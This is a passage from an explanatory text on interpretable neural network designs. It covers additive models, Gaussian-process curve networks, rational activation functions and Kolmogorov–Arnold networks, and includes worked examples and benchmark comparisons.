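Cynthia Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability also starts from the fact that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. If that set of models is large, Rudin argues, it probably contains at least one that people can understand. She also argues that interpretability may improve the final accuracy, because data analysis goes in rounds, and someone who can see what a model has learned can spot errors in the data and correct them before the next round.

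The claim applies to data whose inputs are meaningful on their own, such as age or blood pressure. It doesn't carry over directly to images, because the effect of one pixel depends on the pixels around it, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a curve for that pixel. Even in a table, the relevant pattern may involve many inputs at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when such high-order interactions dominate. As an extreme example, no sum of curves and surfaces can reproduce a rule that depends on whether an odd number of three inputs equal 1, for much the same reason that curves alone cannot reproduce XOR.

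Because there are many good models, one of them is likely to be interpretable, but this isn't guaranteed, and finding it can take some searching. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) usually did best. In classification, the ranking was not stable, and the measurable properties of a dataset did not reliably indicate which method would do best.

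The benchmarks support a weaker version of Rudin's position. On many tabular datasets, an additive model with pairwise interactions is nearly as accurate as a black box, and on some, such as California Housing in Koike's comparison, it matches or beats a standard one. Results from TabArena and the newer foundation models suggest that an additive model will usually be somewhat less accurate than the best available method.

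### Curves within curves

An additive model with pairs handles interactions by adding surfaces. Sun and colleagues handled them in 2020 by putting Kolmogorov's outer functions back, so that every component is still a curve. For D inputs, their network uses Kolmogorov's formula with R + 1 terms. The number R, which they call the *repetition level*, is the only setting for the network's wiring. Each term (in their vocabulary, a "unit") has D inner curves and one outer curve, so the total number of curves is

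(R + 1) × (D + 1)

At R = 0 the network is an additive model whose sum passes through one more learned curve. It can compute XOR with two straight lines as inner curves and an outer curve that is 0 at 0, 1 at 1 and 0 at 2. At R = 1 the network can multiply any two numbers, using the two parabolas from Kolmogorov's formula. R = 2D gives the theorem's full number of terms.

The network has no separate weights or biases, because the curves absorb them. Each curve follows a handful of *control points*, which training moves sideways and up or down by gradient descent. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points, fills in the rest. For control points at positions x with heights y, the curve's height at a new position x* is

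φ(x*) = k(x*)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

Here k(x*) lists how similar x* is to each control point, K lists how similar the control points are to each other, I is the identity matrix and σₙ² is the assumed amount of noise in the heights. Similarity falls with distance. Sun and colleagues use the rational quadratic kernel, which in its simplest version gives two positions at distance d a similarity of 1/(1 + d²/2).

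The noise term keeps the curve from passing exactly through every control point. If the noise term is 0.1 and there is a single control point of height 1 at position 0, the curve reaches 0.91 there and falls to 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.30 at a distance of 2. Adding a second control point of height 1 at position 0.1 raises the curve to 0.95 at position 0. If the second point instead has height −1, the curve reaches only 0.05 at position 0, because the method treats such a sharp difference between neighbouring points mostly as noise.

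Sun and colleagues preferred this to splines partly because it gives each curve an explicit formula, a weighted sum of bumps with one centred on each control point. The formula is exact, but it is not a short expression that a person would recognise, such as a sine or a square, so in practice the explanation consists of the plots.

### The banknote test

The test was to tell genuine banknotes from forged ones. The dataset describes 1,372 notes by four attributes of their images. Three are the variance, skewness and kurtosis of a filtered version of the image, which describe the spread and shape of its distribution of values, and the fourth is the entropy of the image. Sun and colleagues added a fifth attribute of random noise to see whether the network would ignore it. They used two terms (R = 1), with six curves per term and six control points per curve. The resulting 12 curves had 72 control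 points, or 144 trainable coordinates. With the theorem's full R = 10, the same five inputs would need 11 × 6 = 66 curves.

After about 120 passes through the training data, the network classified every note correctly, in both the 70 percent used for training and the 30 percent held back. Sun and colleagues report 99.2 percent accuracy for a support vector machine, an older method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The difference is three of about 412 held-back notes, on a single random split. The result shows that 12 smooth curves are enough for this task, but not that the network is generally more accurate. The dataset is easy, so an additive model with five curves might have done nearly as well.

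The outer curve of the first term spans a range of about 0.8 and that of the second about 0.25, so the first term has more influence on the answer. Variance, skewness and kurtosis matter most in the first term, while the second depends almost entirely on kurtosis. The curves for entropy span a narrow range, and those for the noise attribute are nearly flat. This suggests that about six of the 12 curves, four inner and two outer, largely determine the answer.

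They are harder to read than six curves of an additive model, though. In an additive model, a rise of 0.2 in one curve always adds 0.2 to the sum. Here the same rise changes the output a lot if the term's total lies on a steep part of the outer curve and hardly at all if it lies on a flat part. If the outer curve has a peak, the rise can raise the output for some notes and lower it for others. An input such as kurtosis also acts through both terms. The number of curves is therefore an incomplete measure of how hard the model is to read, because much of the difficulty lies in how the curves combine.

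### Was there a trade-off?

Sun and colleagues claim that their network exhibits a trade-off between expressive power and "interpretation complexity". They measured only expressive power, finding that networks with more terms, or more control points per curve, settled at a lower loss (the numerical error that training tries to reduce). They judged interpretation complexity from plots of the curves, without testing any readers. They say that users are not sensitive to small variations in a curve and confuse the roles of several terms, and that accuracy improves on a logarithmic scale while difficulty grows linearly or even exponentially.

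Later and parallel user studies allow a rough check of how fast the difficulty grows. A curve that zigzags through six control points has four kinks between its ends, and one that zigzags through twelve has ten. The formula from Kruschel and colleagues' study of kinks gives an effort of 3.9 for the first curve and 5.0 for the second on the nine-point scale. Each further doubling of the control points adds about one point, so the difficulty of a single curve grows more slowly than Sun and colleagues suggest.

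The number of curves may matter more. Before their main study, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people reading charts of 4 to 12 inputs and found that reading took longer when there were more line graphs. The time grows exponentially in their fitted formula because they chose to model its logarithm. The formula explains only about a third of the variation, and none of their charts fed one curve into another. The claim that extra terms confuse people is plausible, but these studies do not test it.

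The network with two terms already classified every banknote correctly, so a lower loss on this task could only bring its outputs closer to 0 and 1. Increasing the number of curves from 12 to 66 would make the explanation longer without correcting any classifications.

A larger R does not force the explanation to grow either. A network with 11 terms can represent everything that one with two terms can, by leaving the curves of the other nine flat. The nearly flat curves for the noise attribute show that training can leave a component almost unused. Counting the curves that still affect the output as R increases would help test whether training does the same with spare terms. Sun and colleagues leave reducing R without losing accuracy to future work.

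They also suggest using the design as the last layer of a deep network to make its decisions easier to follow. The banknote curves are readable partly because their inputs have known definitions. In a deep network, the last layer's inputs would be learned features, possibly polysemantic ones, and someone would have to interpret those before using the curves to explain the network's decisions. *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024) avoids this problem by using Gaussian-process curves in a purely additive model of the original inputs. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks instead stack several layers of learned curves.

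## Rational activation functions in standard networks

A more modest way to add flexibility is to let each layer learn one activation function, which all its units share. A twelve-layer transformer then has twelve learned curves, few enough to print on a page. The rest of the network is unchanged, including the weights, which make up most of its description.

### From one slope to a ratio of polynomials

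PReLU has one adjustable parameter, its slope for negative inputs. Swish, defined as x · sigmoid(αx), also has one, α. Swish is nearly ReLU when α is large and positive, and a straight line when α = 0. Apicella, Donnarumma and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on modern trainable activation functions*, point out that such functions stay close to their original shape and gain little expressive power.

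A *rational activation function* is much freer. It is a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients are trained with the weights:

r(x) = P(x)/Q(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + aₘxᵐ) / (b₀ + b₁x + … + bₙxⁿ)

A common choice is m = 5 and n = 4. *Transformers with Learnable Activation Functions* (Fang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that this is enough to match GELU between −3 and 3. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU used in many language models.

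The danger is division by zero. For example, 1/(1 − x) grows without limit as x approaches 1. Fang and colleagues therefore use the denominator

1 + |b₁x + … + bₙxⁿ|

which is never less than 1. If a₁ and b₁ are 1 and every other coefficient is 0, the function is x/(1 + |x|), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Setting a₁ to 0 and a₂ to 1 turns it into x²/(1 + |x|), a V with a rounded point. The safeguard does not keep the output small, though. If the numerator has the higher degree, the function can still become enormous for large inputs.

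### Approximating a corner

The function |x|, which has a sharp corner at zero, is the standard example of what division adds. ReLU(x) is (|x| + x)/2, so a good approximation to one gives a good approximation to the other. For x between −1 and 1, the best polynomial approximation to |x| of degree n has a maximum error of about 0.28/n. In 1964 Donald Newman constructed rational functions of degree n with an error of at most 3e^(−√n).

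| Degree | Best polynomial error | Newman's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0028 | 0.00014 |
| 400 | 0.0007 | 0.000000006 |

Newman's construction multiplies x by a switch that is close to 1 for positive x and close to −1 for negative x. It begins with a product

q(x) = (c₁ − x)/(c₁ + x) × (c₂ − x)/(c₂ + x) × …

where the c's are positive numbers. If x is positive, every factor lies between −1 and 1, so the product is small unless x is close to zero. Changing the sign of x turns every factor upside down, which makes the product large. The approximation to |x| is then

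r(x) = x × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

With c's of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, q is 1/18 at x = 0.5 and 18 at x = −0.5, and r is about 0.45 in both cases. Adding more c's, clustered near zero, sharpens the corner.

A network can reach a high degree with simple activation functions because feeding one rational function into another multiplies their degrees. Five layers of degree 3 can produce a function of degree 243. *Rational neural networks* (Boullé, Nakatsukasa and Townsend, 2020) uses this to prove that a rational network can approximate ReLU to within an error ε with a number of parameters that grows like log log(1/ε), and that no rational network can do it with slower growth. Conversely, a ReLU network needs a number of parameters that grows at least like log(1/ε) to approximate some small rational networks. Reducing the error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles log(1/ε) from 14 to 28, but raises log log(1/ε) only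 from 2.6 to 3.3.

Tang and Townsend (2026), in *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages*, extended this separation to GELU, Swish, tanh and other smooth activation functions. A rational network can approximate GELU with a size that grows at most like (log log(1/ε))³. Their hard case for the smooth networks is a narrow peak of height 1:

η²/(x² + η²), with η = √ε

For ε = 0.0001, the peak falls to half its height at a distance of 0.01 from the centre. The size of a smooth network with bounded weights limits how sharply its output can bend, so narrower peaks require larger networks, and the required size again grows at least as fast as log(1/ε). The result also covers transformers in which only the feed-forward activation function changes.

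These results describe worst cases and rates of growth, with unknown constants. If every constant were 1, the rational network's bound of (log log(1/ε))³ would be 18 at an error of 10⁻⁶, compared with 14 for the smooth network. The rational bound would become permanently smaller only at errors below about 10⁻⁴⁰. The theorem therefore doesn't settle which kind of network is smaller at practical levels of accuracy.

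### Gains that the theorem does not explain

Tang and Townsend also trained rational networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A plain VGG8 image classifier reached 84.9 percent accuracy with rational functions and 82.2 percent with the best fixed function. A stronger training recipe narrowed the gap to 0.4 percentage points, with rational functions at 92.6 percent and fixed functions at 92.2 percent, each in its best configuration.

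The gains were larger in some simulated control tasks. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged figure uses recorded attempts to learn to run, a rational network with 78,047 parameters scored 92.5. A GELU network of the same width scored 66.1, and a larger GELU network with 627,087 parameters scored 91.0. In Walker2d, the small rational network beat the small GELU network but not the large one.

Tang and Townsend plotted the learned curves and found that most pre-activations fell where the curves were smooth and changed slowly. The networks were making little use of the ability to fit corners and sharp peaks, which is the subject of the theorem. The gains more likely came from easier training than from functions that GELU networks of that size cannot represent, although the experiments do not isolate the cause.

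Division may not be necessary. *Learnable polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim, 2025) argues that polynomials are enough if their starting coefficients keep signals from growing or shrinking across layers. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim trained GPT-2 and the image classifier ConvNeXt with learned polynomials and other learned functions, and report better results than with the usual fixed ones. The rule that activation functions must not be polynomials applies to networks of limited depth, so these results don't contradict it.

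### Flexibility moved into the curve

Many learnable activation functions are small networks in disguise, as Apicella and colleagues show in their survey. PReLU with slope α is a combination of two ordinary ReLU units:

PReLU(a) = ReLU(a) − α ReLU(−a)

A subnetwork equivalent to Swish multiplies the pre-activation a by α, applies the fixed function x × sigmoid(x), and multiplies the result by 1/α. For a = 1 and α = 2, the three steps give 2, 1.76 and 0.88, and Swish gives 0.88 directly. The two weights are *tied*, which means training must keep one equal to the reciprocal of the other.

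The same approach can produce almost any curve. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2019), in *A simple and efficient architecture for trainable activation functions*, replace the activation function with a subnetwork of k units that all use a fixed function g:

f(a) = β₀ + β₁g(α₁a + γ₁) + … + βₖg(αₖa + γₖ)

Such a curve has 3k + 1 parameters. If 3,072 units share one curve with k = 4, the equivalent network with fixed activation functions has 12,288 extra units but only 13 extra parameters, because every copy of the subnetwork has the same weights. The learned curve makes the original network more expressive for its number of parameters by making the activation function flexible instead of adding units and connections. ReLU networks can only approximate most rational functions, and the size bounds above describe how large those networks need to be.

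An experiment in *Adaptive Rational Activations to Boost Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that rational functions can sometimes replace whole blocks of a trained network. It replaced blocks of a deep image classifier with single rational functions and retrained the surrounding blocks for 15 passes through the data. The smaller network sometimes did better than the original. This does not show that each rational function computed what the missing block had computed, because the surrounding blocks may have learned to do part of that computation.

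Explanation complexity depends heavily on how many units share a curve. A model of the same shape as GPT-2 small needs 12 curves if each layer has one, and 36,864 if each unit has its own. Yin, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity*, had groups of units share a rational function. When they adapted a pretrained image model to CIFAR-100, increasing the number of groups per layer from 8 to 64 raised accuracy from about 77.6 to 79.6 percent but required eight times as many curves. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, including one inside a small language model that uses rational functions, rely much more heavily on learned curves.

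Using one curve per layer adds only about ten numbers to the explanation for thousands of units, but it may also complicate the explanation indirectly. A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its pre-activation, so any positive output equals the pre-activation. The curves that Tang and Townsend found in their image classifier dip near zero and then rise into a bump, so different pre-activations can produce the same output, which makes every unit in the layer a little harder to interpret. Fixed activation functions can also differ in how interpretable they leave the units, so a comparison would have to include the trained weights as well as the curve.

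### What the learned shapes reveal

Fang and colleagues trained two transformers on English Wikipedia to fill in missing words. Both had twelve layers and about 110 million parameters. One used GELU, and the other used a separate rational function in each layer, initialized as a copy of GELU, which added 108 parameters. The rational model's validation loss was slightly lower, at 1.611 against 1.645, but its training took about 16 hours instead of 12.

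None of the twelve curves still looked like GELU after training. They differed from layer to layer, and some rose and fell more than once. When Fang and colleagues trained the model further on particular tasks, the curves in the top layers changed most, which fits earlier findings about which layers change. These changes also seem to offer a way to see what each task requires.

However, the changes to the curves contributed little to performance. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the model averaged 79.40 when the curves could change and 79.28 when they were frozen after pretraining. With only 100 examples per task, frozen curves did slightly better.

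On two of the tasks, the top layer's curve stayed very close to zero, and Fang and colleagues suggest that this feed-forward layer may contribute little and could be removed. But a nearly flat curve is not enough to show that a layer is unimportant, because dividing the curve by 100 and multiplying the layer's output weights by 100 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Removing the layer and measuring the loss would be a better test, which Fang and colleagues leave to future work.

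Selecting activation functions from a known set avoids having to identify an unfamiliar curve. In *Flex-Act* (Kumar, Ritscher and colleagues, 2026), each layer's activation function is selected from ReLU, Leaky ReLU (which has a small fixed slope for negative inputs), sigmoid, tanh and the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. Training starts with a random blend of the five and gradually shifts nearly all the weight to one. To test whether the selection is meaningful, Kumar and colleagues generated data from y = a(5x₁), where a was one of the five functions, and added three irrelevant inputs. Their method recovered the right function in each case.

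The method needed a correction to do this. Without it, the method tended to stay with ReLU or Leaky ReLU whatever the data, because functions with large outputs also receive large training signals. The correction favours functions with smaller slopes, by an amount the researcher sets. The function selected for a layer can therefore reflect the selection method as well as the task, and real data has no known right answer to check it against.

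Flex-Act still improved accuracy despite its restricted choice of activation functions. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer image network reached 79.3 percent accuracy with Flex-Act, 77.7 with ReLU and 77.6 with PReLU. A method that learns blends of the identity, ReLU and tanh reached only 76.8 percent, even though a blend can take many more shapes than a single chosen function. The Flex-Act network was also simpler to describe than the blended one.

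*PolyGLU* (Medeiros, 2026) applied a similar method to a 597-million-parameter language model in which each unit selects among ReLU, tanh, SiLU (Swish with α = 1) and GELU. GELU is the most common selection in the early layers, while tanh accounts for 50 to 65 percent of units in the deep layers.

The map is easy to misread, because it leaves out half of the mechanism. Each unit's score for function k is

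score = αₖ + βₖ f(h)ₖ

where αₖ is the unit's own fixed preference and the other term comes from a small network that all units in the layer share and that responds to the current text. The map shows which αₖ is largest. But Medeiros also reports that the four preferences were nearly equal for every unit, partly because a programming error had pushed them towards zero for the first half of training. The shared network made almost all the decisions. On any one text, then, most units in a layer probably used the same function, whatever colour they have on the map. Medeiros did not train an otherwise identical model with a standard activation function, so it is also unclear whether the choice improved the model.

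Even a correct map would describe only part of the computation. Both units in the earlier XOR network use ReLU and differ only in their biases, yet one counts the ones in the input and the other detects whether both inputs are 1. Likewise, the curve of a language model's layer describes one step that thousands of units share, but finding out which words or ideas activate those units requires examining the weights.

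### When a learned curve explodes

Flexible curves can also make training fail. Surdej, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness*, used rational functions with a cubic numerator and a quadratic denominator in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The program included a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward. In a simulated robot task called Sweep, one layer of the critic learned this function:

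3.86x³ + 123x² − 375x − 1114

The denominator's adjustable coefficients had shrunk to zero, so the denominator was always 1. An input of 0 gave −1,114, and an input of 10 gave about 11,300. These large outputs made the critic greatly overestimate future rewards, and the program did not improve at the task. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard range, made such large outputs more common. Surdej and colleagues did not find them in Atari games, so the problem may be specific to tasks with continuous movements.

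The readable curve was useful here because its short formula shows the fault directly, though it does not explain how the critic evaluates a situation.

Surdej and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the constant a₀ from the numerator and adding |x/c|⁴ to the denominator, where c is fixed. The denominator then grows faster than the cubic numerator, so the output approaches zero for very large inputs. Across 30 control tasks, this version did much better than the original and about as well as ReLU when the researchers periodically reset the networks' parameters.

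The restriction's effect on *continual learning*, where a network has to keep learning as its task changes, depended on how the tasks changed. Surdej and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with random labels, which they reshuffled repeatedly over 60 tasks. Networks with the restricted functions lost their ability to learn new labels sooner than networks with the original ones, as the restricted functions' denominators grew until many outputs were close to zero. Penalising large coefficients largely prevented this, but the same penalty reduced performance in reinforcement learning. On a different sequence of tasks based on CIFAR-100, the restricted version did better than the original on later tasks.

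A network may not need an activation function with a learned shape to stay adaptable. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) identifies a moderate slope for negative inputs as an important predictor of whether a network can keep learning. Two simple functions designed to have such a slope improved adaptation, even though they are less flexible than rational functions.

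## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on scientific problems

Sun and colleagues' network has two layers of curves because Kolmogorov's formula does, but a *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* (KAN) can have any number of layers of any width. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *KAN* with scientists in mind, who often want a formula as well as a prediction. They claimed that KANs were more accurate and interpretable than ordinary networks on small scientific problems.

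### A curve on every connection

In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve instead of a weight, and the node at the end only adds:

yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. A network's shape is a list of the number of nodes in each layer. For example, [2, 5, 1] has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 curves. An additive model of n inputs has the shape [n, 1], and Kolmogorov's formula has the shape [n, 2n + 1, 1].

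Each curve is a fixed function plus a spline:

φ(x) = w₁ SiLU(x) + w₂ (c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …)

The B's are *B-splines*, smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. The *grid size* G is the number of intervals into which the designer divides the curve's input range, and a larger G allows finer detail. With cubic pieces there are G + 3 bumps, and training sets their coefficients c. Each bump covers at most four neighbouring intervals, so changing one coefficient bends the curve only nearby. At a grid point, the spline's height is a weighted average of three neighbouring coefficients, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Liu and colleagues usually start with a coarse grid, fit a finer spline to each trained curve, and continue training from there.

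A KAN layer has many more parameters than an ordinary layer of the same size. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) gives the count for a KAN layer with n inputs and m outputs as nm(G + k + 3) + m, where G is the number of grid intervals and k is the degree of the polynomial pieces. An ordinary layer has nm + m. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs, G = 5 and k = 3, the KAN layer has 110,100 parameters and the ordinary layer has 10,100. An ordinary network with as many parameters as a KAN can therefore be about 3.3 times as wide, and *seqKAN* (2025) concludes that a KAN is worthwhile only if it needs considerably fewer and narrower layers.

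Extra depth can keep the curves simple. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *KAN*, fitted this function of four inputs:

exp(½[sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²))])

A network of shape [4, 9, 1], the shape in Kolmogorov's theorem, learned 45 curves, some of which oscillated wildly. A three-layer network of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] learned 11 smooth curves and had a lower error.

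### From curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues' standard example is exp(sin(πx) + y²). They start with a network that is larger than necessary, here [2, 5, 1], and add a penalty to the prediction error during training. One part of the penalty is the total size of the curves, where a curve's size is its average magnitude over the data. The other is the entropy of each layer:

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is curve i's share of the layer's total size. The total size is the same for one curve as for two half-size copies of it. The entropy is 0 for the single curve and 0.69 for the two copies, so it discourages duplicates.

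The curves at four of the five hidden nodes shrink toward zero. Pruning then removes every node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has a size below 0.01, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three curves. They look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user can identify the functions by eye or ask the software for suggestions. For each candidate function f, the software finds the numbers a, b, c and d that make c · f(ax + b) + d fit the curve best.

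Training resumes with only these numbers adjustable. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the software prints a formula equivalent to

1.0 × exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x))

The computation is easy to follow by hand. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the hidden node adds 1 and 1, and the output is e², or about 7.39.

Flexible curves shorten the explanation of what a Kolmogorov–Arnold network computes. When the grid was too coarse for one curve to take the right shape, the network tended to combine several instead, and Liu and colleagues found the result harder to interpret.

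Multiplication is more awkward, because the nodes can only add. A [2, 5, 1] network trained on xy shrank to [2, 2, 1] and used the identity

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can multiply x and y with two hidden nodes, using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x² + y²))/2. One node computes x + y from two straight lines, and the other computes x² + y² from two parabolas. For x = 3 and y = 4, the nodes hold 7 and 25, and the output is 7²/2 − 25/2 = 12. This single multiplication uses six curves, and a reader who doesn't know the identity may not recognise it. A network of the same shape can fit xy equally well using ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so even a perfect fit by a minimal network doesn't show how it computes the product.

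Sometimes a KAN finds a shorter route than its designers expected. The theory of relativity combines two speeds u and v, as fractions of the speed of light, into (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues planned a five-layer network for this, but pruning left only two layers. In hindsight they recognised a known trick:

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

Physicists call artanh u the *rapidity*. If both speeds are 0.5, each rapidity is 0.549, the sum is 1.099, and its tanh is 0.8. Liu and colleagues caution that such compact solutions can complicate interpretation. Someone who had never heard of rapidity would have found the smaller network harder to understand than the larger one.

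### Accuracy against size

Liu and colleagues prove that if a KAN with smooth curves can represent the target exactly, then a KAN with cubic splines on a grid of size G can approximate it with an error of at most C/G⁴, where C is a constant. Doubling the grid size divides this bound by 16, however many inputs there are.

They present this as a way to beat the *curse of dimensionality*, the rapid growth in the number of parameters that many methods need as inputs are added. But the constant C depends on the target and can grow with the number of inputs, and a given target may not have a smooth representation. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024, last revised 2025), a critical assessment, Hou, Ji and colleagues write that such claims lack a rigorous foundation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that assuming a smooth representation is strong and that the rate should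 not be expected in every application.

On five formulas with known smooth representations, the KANs' errors fell nearly as fast as the theory predicts, while ordinary networks improved more slowly and soon levelled off. With 1,000 training examples of exp(sin(πx) + y²), making the curves more flexible helped the [2, 5, 1] network only up to a grid size of about 50. Beyond that it began to overfit, fitting the training data better and new data worse. The [2, 1, 1] network, which is easier to read, reached a lower error on new data and tolerated finer grids.

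These tests assume the designer already knows a suitable shape. For a harder test, Liu and colleagues chose 15 special functions of two variables from mathematics and physics, such as Bessel functions, which have no obvious KAN representation. On all 15, KANs were more accurate than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. For one Bessel function, the best KAN had an error of 0.000015 and the best ordinary network 0.00035. On 27 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, though, the two kinds of network did about equally well. Liu and colleagues suspect these formulas are too easy, since most vary smoothly or in one direction, while special functions often oscillate.

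KANs had their largest advantage on a differential equation, Poisson's equation on a square. A KAN with about 100 parameters had a squared error 100 times smaller than that of an ordinary network with about 10,000. Liu and colleagues say the comparison may be unfair because the solution, sin(πx) sin(πy²), suits a KAN.

### Knots and trapped electrons

Researchers used two research problems to test whether KANs can help scientists find laws. The first concerns mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. A knot's *signature* is a whole number that stays the same however the loop is deformed. In 2021 a team from DeepMind trained a network with about 300,000 parameters to predict the signature from 17 other properties of a knot. The network was right 78 percent of the time, and studying which inputs mattered most led mathematicians to a new theorem.

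A [17, 1, 14] KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6 percent. This is little evidence of an advantage specific to KANs, because a group at Georgia Tech then reached 80 percent with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, as Liu and colleagues themselves report. The KAN did make the important inputs easy to spot, since most of its 17 input curves were small. The inputs that stood out were λ, μᵣ and μᵢ, three numbers that describe the geometry around the knot.

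Liu and colleagues then trained KANs on these three inputs and converted them to formulas:

| Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human: λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | 83.1% |
| From a [3, 1] KAN | 62.6% |
| From a [3, 1, 1] KAN | 71.9% |
| From a [3, 2, 1] KAN | 84.0% |
| From a [3, 2, 1] KAN, assuming a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |

The 84.0 percent formula is a nest of exponentials, with a sine, a tangent and an arctangent inside. Its values nevertheless agree almost exactly with those of the human formula (R² = 0.997). The KAN had learned nearly the right function, but sums and curves are a poor vocabulary for describing a ratio. When Liu and colleagues told the software to look for a ratio, it returned

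4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²)

which resembles the human formula apart from the extra μᵢ term and the unequal coefficients. The decisive hint came from people who had already seen the answer.

Liu and colleagues also looked for relations among all 18 properties without choosing one to predict. They trained 200 networks and found three relations, all already known, one of which holds by definition. They state that they had not yet discovered anything new.

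The second problem concerns electrons in materials with an irregular structure, which can trap them. In some simplified models, a boundary separates the conditions under which electrons move freely from those under which they are trapped. For one of these models the exact boundary is

αE + 2λ − 2 = 0

where E is the electron's energy and α and λ describe the material. Liu and colleagues had a KAN learn the boundary from simulated data, with each curve restricted to a line or a parabola. Its formula had seven terms and classified 99.0 percent of cases correctly, against 99.2 percent for the exact one. They suggest crossing out the four terms with small coefficients. Dividing the rest by 21.06 gives

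αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0

so the form is right but the constant is not, perhaps because the deleted terms were compensating for it.

Another model has the boundary λ cosh p = E + eᵖ. In Liu and colleagues' account, a hypothetical student first tries a network that is too small and gets about 75 percent accuracy. A larger one reaches 98.4 percent, and converting it automatically gives a long formula with nested sines and arctangents that reaches 97.1 percent. The student then chooses functions by hand. Guessing that p enters through cosh gives a shorter formula with 96.6 percent accuracy, and using only lines and parabolas gives one with 95.4 percent. Neither has the form of the exact boundary, which multiplies λ by cosh p, a product that a KAN must again build from squares.

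Liu and colleagues consider this interaction a strength because the user can see intermediate results and test hypotheses. Conventional symbolic regression usually returns a formula or fails. However, the student's guesses were good partly because whoever wrote the story knew the answer. Without such help, KANs are weak at finding formulas. They rank second to last on GEOBENCH, a symbolic-regression benchmark, according to the conference version.

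### Controlled comparisons

Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks at an equal number of parameters, and again at an equal number of arithmetic operations. The second comparison is much less favorable to KANs because, by their formulas, a KAN with G = 5 and k = 3 needs about 262 operations per connection, whereas an ordinary network needs about 2.

With equal parameter counts, KANs did better than ordinary networks on seven of eight special functions taken from the original paper. With equal operation counts, they did better on two, worse on one and about the same on the rest. Outside formulas, ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text datasets. Hou and colleagues also conclude that KANs do better only at symbolic regression, and they report that KANs are 1.36 to 100 times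 slower. Liu and colleagues had reported a slowdown of about 10 times, which they regard as an engineering problem.

Yu and colleagues then gave the ordinary networks B-spline activation functions. These networks matched or beat KANs on all eight special functions, so the gain in accuracy seems to come from the flexible curves rather than from placing them on the connections.

Where the splines are placed may still matter for interpretability. Liu and colleagues tried putting splines at the nodes of networks with ordinary weights, and found these networks much less readable than KANs on the same examples. They suspect that the weights leave the curves too much freedom. The finding is based on plots of a few small examples, but it fits the comparison by Yu and colleagues. Together, the results suggest that learned curves can make a network more accurate wherever they are placed, and that removing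 the weights makes the curves easier to read.

KANs can forget old material when they learn new material, contrary to one of the original claims. Liu and colleagues expected KANs to avoid this because a B-spline affects only a small part of a curve, and their KANs did retain what they had learned about a function of one variable with five peaks. Yu and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which networks learned to recognise handwritten digits in three batches. After the third batch, the KANs got none of the digits from the first two right, while an ordinary network with about 400,000 parameters still got 74 percent of the first and 65 percent of the second. The five peaks occupy separate parts of one input's range, but images of different digits use the same pixels at the same brightness, so learning a new digit can alter the same parts of the same curves.

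### Curves without a stable meaning

Training a KAN from different random starting points can produce different explanations. In the exp(sin(πx) + y²) example, some starting points left more nodes than necessary after pruning. In an artificial dataset with two hidden relations among its variables, one starting point led to the first relation and another to the second. Both were correct, so the variation was useful here, but a scientist with real data cannot check a formula against known relations in this way.

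Individual curves can also be meaningless even if the network is accurate. Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, which they revised in October 2026, trained a KAN on sin(x)/x. They used a later version of the design that has nodes for multiplication, so the network could have learned sin(x) on one connection and 1/x on another. It fitted the function well with two curves that resembled neither. For any function h that is never zero,

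sin(x)/x = [sin(x) h(x)] × [1/(x h(x))]

and accuracy alone gives training no reason to prefer the version without h. Correlated inputs give additive models a similar freedom, but here it arises with a single input.

Naming the curves after training has another weakness, because the software usually fits each curve separately. Suppose the inputs to an exponential should sum to 2, but one named function makes the sum 0.1 too high. The output rises from 7.39 to 8.17, so an error that looks harmless on the inner curve changes the answer by more than 10 percent. Retraining the remaining parameters can correct some of this error, but only if the chosen functions are close to the right ones.

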